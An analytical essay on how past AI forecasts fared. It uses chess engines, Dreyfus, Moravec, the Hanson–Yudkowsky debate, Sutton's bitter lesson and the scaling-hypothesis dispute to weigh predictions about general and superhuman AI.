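In 1996 Hofstadter treated Deep Blue as a discovery about chess, saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Music and literature still seemed to him out of reach for machines. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 interview with Kim, he said he had expected machines to need hundreds of years to come close to the human mind, but now thought they might overtake people in five or twenty years. The interview also lists Deep Blue among the early shocks. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* notes that he had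 been an energetic critic of GPT-2 and GPT-3. His change of mind shows how far results had departed from one careful thinker's expectations, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of the models.

Hofstadter was particularly surprised that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Signals do travel one way during a single pass through the network, but when a model writes out its reasoning, it feeds what it has written into the next pass, which creates a loop.

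### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) attacked the idea that chess was a step towards general intelligence. He objected to the belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, which would mean that methods that worked on easy problems should eventually work on hard ones. He divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that programs could handle two, while serious progress on the others would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example. He put chess in the harder group because a good player senses which part of the board matters before calculating.

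In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the mistake of treating limited early success as a sign that a project will succeed. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this mistake to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Dreyfus was wrong about chess itself. The program Mac Hack beat him in 1967, and Seymour Papert's reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" followed by one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". But Dreyfus was right that strong chess programs would not lead to general intelligence. Chess engines eventually surpassed the best human players without gaining abilities outside chess.

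The objection has held up less well against neural networks. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, reviewed the four fields in which Dreyfus saw stagnation and judged that neural networks had overtaken people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving. AI proofs of famous conjectures have since weakened that exception. A defender can fairly answer that Dreyfus was criticising programs built from hand-written rules and symbols, an approach that Dreyfus and Dreyfus later contrasted with research on neural networks. But today's networks run on ordinary digital chips, so AI needed a different kind of program, not a different kind of computer.

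Bar-Hillel's warning still holds, but it is hard to apply in advance, because chess engines in 1985 and language models in 2020 were both improving steadily. The breadth of improvement was a useful early clue. GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at translation, arithmetic and trivia, while each new version of Belle was better only at chess.

### Forecasts from computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec relied on scale more than other forecasters did. He argued in the 1970s that AI was failing mostly for lack of computing power. In 1998 he estimated that a computer needed about a billion instructions a second to match the retina, which detects edges and movement much as a robot's vision program does. Because the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, he calculated that matching the whole brain would take roughly 10^14 instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach this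 speed in the 2020s and intelligent programs to follow soon after.

The hardware Moravec forecast arrived on time. A top graphics card for home computers, released in 2022 for about $1,600, performs around 8 × 10^13 operations a second. But Moravec's figure covers only running a mind, not training one. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 required about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take that card roughly 8,000 years.

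Moravec also forecast the order in which machines would master human skills, comparing computing power to a flood rising over a landscape. He placed chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination among the peaks. Machines did master chess early, and manual work is still hard for robots, but machines could converse fluently several years before they could prove theorems that mathematicians cared about. Computing power alone was a poor guide to the order because progress also depended on training data, which was abundant for conversation.

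Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* revived Moravec's approach in much more detail, comparing the computation needed for training with several estimates based on the brain and evolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes how this and other forecasts have changed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system that can do most valuable mental work as well as people can, but each forecast uses its own definition.

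| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Forecasting site Metaculus | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Models based on computing power | About 2050 (in 2020) | Around 2030 (with updated trends) |

Sarma and colleagues don't treat any of these dates as reliable. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in the assumptions move forecasts based on computing power by decades. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The same researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

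Still, all three moved in the same direction, which is informative. Forecasters used to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, so the predicted date kept moving later. Recently it has come closer. Experts also underestimated particular achievements. In a 2025 survey, one quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came the next year. These forecasts were wrong about the speed of improvement, which doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

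### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the value of content

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether AI would advance mainly through accumulated content or better architecture. Hanson thought a capable mind consists mostly of a great many useful facts and skills. He thought no single insight could supply these, so he expected progress to be gradual and shared among many organisations. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing common-sense facts into a database since 1984.

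Yudkowsky replied by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A few million years of changes to a similar brain had produced a species that could acquire its own content, so he argued that a small team with the right design might not need content from anyone else. If the resulting AI could also improve its own design, it might surpass the rest of the world very quickly, a scenario he called "FOOM".

Language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. They need enormous amounts of content, as Hanson expected, and the leading companies get similar results from similar transformers. But a short, general learning method extracted that content from ordinary text, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than to a project like Cyc. After DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate. Hanson answered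 that Go was one narrow task. The evidence from board games supports him on that point, because each trained network could play only its own game.

Hanson's forecast of how concentrated progress would be has also been more accurate so far. The best models from rival companies score within a few points of one another on Epoch AI's index, and no project has pulled far ahead of the others. This doesn't settle the argument about self-improvement, because companies have only recently begun to automate AI research.

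### The bitter lesson

In a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general rule from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually somebody overtakes them with a general method that makes better use of growing computing power. Sutton singled out two such methods, search and learning. He called the lesson bitter because researchers keep having to relearn it.

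Genewein and colleagues explain why this might be true in general. Learning is a search through possible models of the world, and planning is a search through possible futures. If search is central to intelligence, more computation means more search and therefore more intelligence.

Later events in chess fit Sutton's rule well. In 2023 Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation they had refined for years, because the neural network had made it unnecessary. But Stockfish still depends on elaborate pruning rules, and the Chessformer network beat larger rivals partly because its designers built the geometry of the chessboard into it.

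Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, replied within days of Sutton's essay that human ingenuity was still needed, but in a different part of the work. Image networks, for example, work well because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton's rule is compatible with some of this, since he recommends general methods and doesn't claim that any method will do. His claim is therefore weaker than the scaling hypothesis, under which no redesign is necessary. Sutton has become a critic of language models, arguing in 2025 that they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

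Kriuk makes a different objection, that scale doesn't let a model change its own structure. A transformer with 70 billion parameters remains a transformer even when a simple decision tree would suit the problem better. This objection was stronger before models could write and run code. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route-finding program for a maze game, which changed the system that solved the problem without changing the model's network. The model could write a decision tree just as easily.

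### The scaling hypothesis and the wall

The best-known statement of the hypothesis is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales well, they need only train larger versions on more varied data. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to predict everything in the data. On this view, a network that has already learned the easy patterns can reduce its error further only by learning something like reasoning. Gwern expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3, which many researchers then regarded as an expensive curiosity.

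Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, argued against relying on scale in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022. He wrote that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them, and that these laws are only observed patterns that could stop holding, like Moore's law for computer chips. Larger models still made things up and failed at simple reasoning. Marcus proposed combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

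This failed badly as a forecast of a stall. Sarma and colleagues report that the best score on the MMLU test rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. Models have since done harder things, including new mathematics. All three parts of Gwern's forecast have come true to a considerable extent: models improved, began to do new kinds of things, and did so across many subjects.

The reasons behind the two forecasts were closer in accuracy than the forecasts themselves. Much of the progress after GPT-4 came from training with rewards and from written reasoning, rather than from lower prediction error alone. Some of the most impressive systems also pair a network with exact symbolic tools such as proof checkers and programming languages, which is close to what Marcus recommended. Models still make things up. A supporter of scale can fairly say that these additions are simple, general and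 use a lot of computation, so they belong to the same family of methods. But the progress took more than training a bigger network on more text, and nobody has tested how far GPT-3's recipe alone would get with a 2026 budget.

Sarma and colleagues write that whether scaling is sufficient is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They separate the question of whether gains will continue from the question of whether those gains lead to general intelligence, since the two are easy to confuse. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that the gains don't lead to general intelligence, because models that predict one token after another lack a model of the world and can't plan. He proposes networks that learn by predicting abstract descriptions of what they observe. In a more pessimistic version of this view, current systems couldn't even invent the design that would replace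 them.

The review suggests checking whether the next generation of very large models can handle unfamiliar tasks, reason about causes and carry out long projects. Since the review appeared in April 2026, Astra has learned nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and METR's time horizons have grown at least as fast as in the review's quicker scenario. Both results favour those who expect the current approach to keep working, and they count against a flat claim that such models can't plan. They are weaker evidence about scale, because Astra's developers also changed its training and memory software.

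### From chess to superhuman general AI

Some forecasters use chess to predict what happens after machines reach human level. Progress in chess engines didn't slow at that point, so perhaps progress in general systems won't either.

| Year | Event | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack plays in human tournaments | 1500 |
| 1983 | Belle earns the title of US master | 2250 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, beats a grandmaster | 2550 |
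| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 2800 (Kasparov's rating) |

Chess engines took thirty years to improve from the level of an ordinary club player to that of the world champion, gaining an average of a little over 40 rating points a year. Nothing unusual happened as they passed the champion, and they are now hundreds of points stronger. The best human rating reflects human ability, so there is no reason for a search program's progress to stop there.

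The time programs take to cross the range of human ability varies a lot. Chess programs took nine years to go from beating a grandmaster to beating the world champion. In Go, AlphaGo beat the European champion, a fairly weak professional, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, five months later. Chess would have been a bad guide to the timing in Go, so neither game is likely to be a good guide to the timing for general ability.

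Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau near human level is unlikely, mostly for reasons that don't come from chess. Computers can run faster, hold more in working memory, copy a trained system exactly and pool what many copies have learned, and all of these advantages grow with computing power. Even if no better model appeared, they estimate that better chips and algorithms would reduce the cost of running a fixed workload to a quarter or less of the previous year's cost, every year. If it fell to exactly a quarter each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

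Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies of a model wouldn't make any single copy more intelligent, but they think a large, well-organised group of copies might reach superintelligence. Their threshold is outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. Chess gives some reason to doubt that a large group would do so well. In 1999 Kasparov beat the public in a game where they voted on their moves after young masters had made suggestions. More than 50,000 people took part over the whole game, and Kasparov found it exceptionally hard. Research may suit large groups better than chess does, because people can divide it into parts and check each part separately.

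A more serious weakness in the analogy is that the rules of chess determine who won, however strong the players are. AlphaZero could train far beyond any human teacher because every game ended with a reliable result. A network trained only to imitate people doesn't learn from results in this way, which is why Karvonen's Chess-GPT, trained to continue human games, played below its own ability. Genewein and colleagues suggest that self-improvement may stall or go wrong if methods of evaluation can't keep up with the systems they evaluate. Mathematics and programming already have automatic checks, but it may take years to find out whether a legal strategy or an economic policy worked, and even then experts may disagree.
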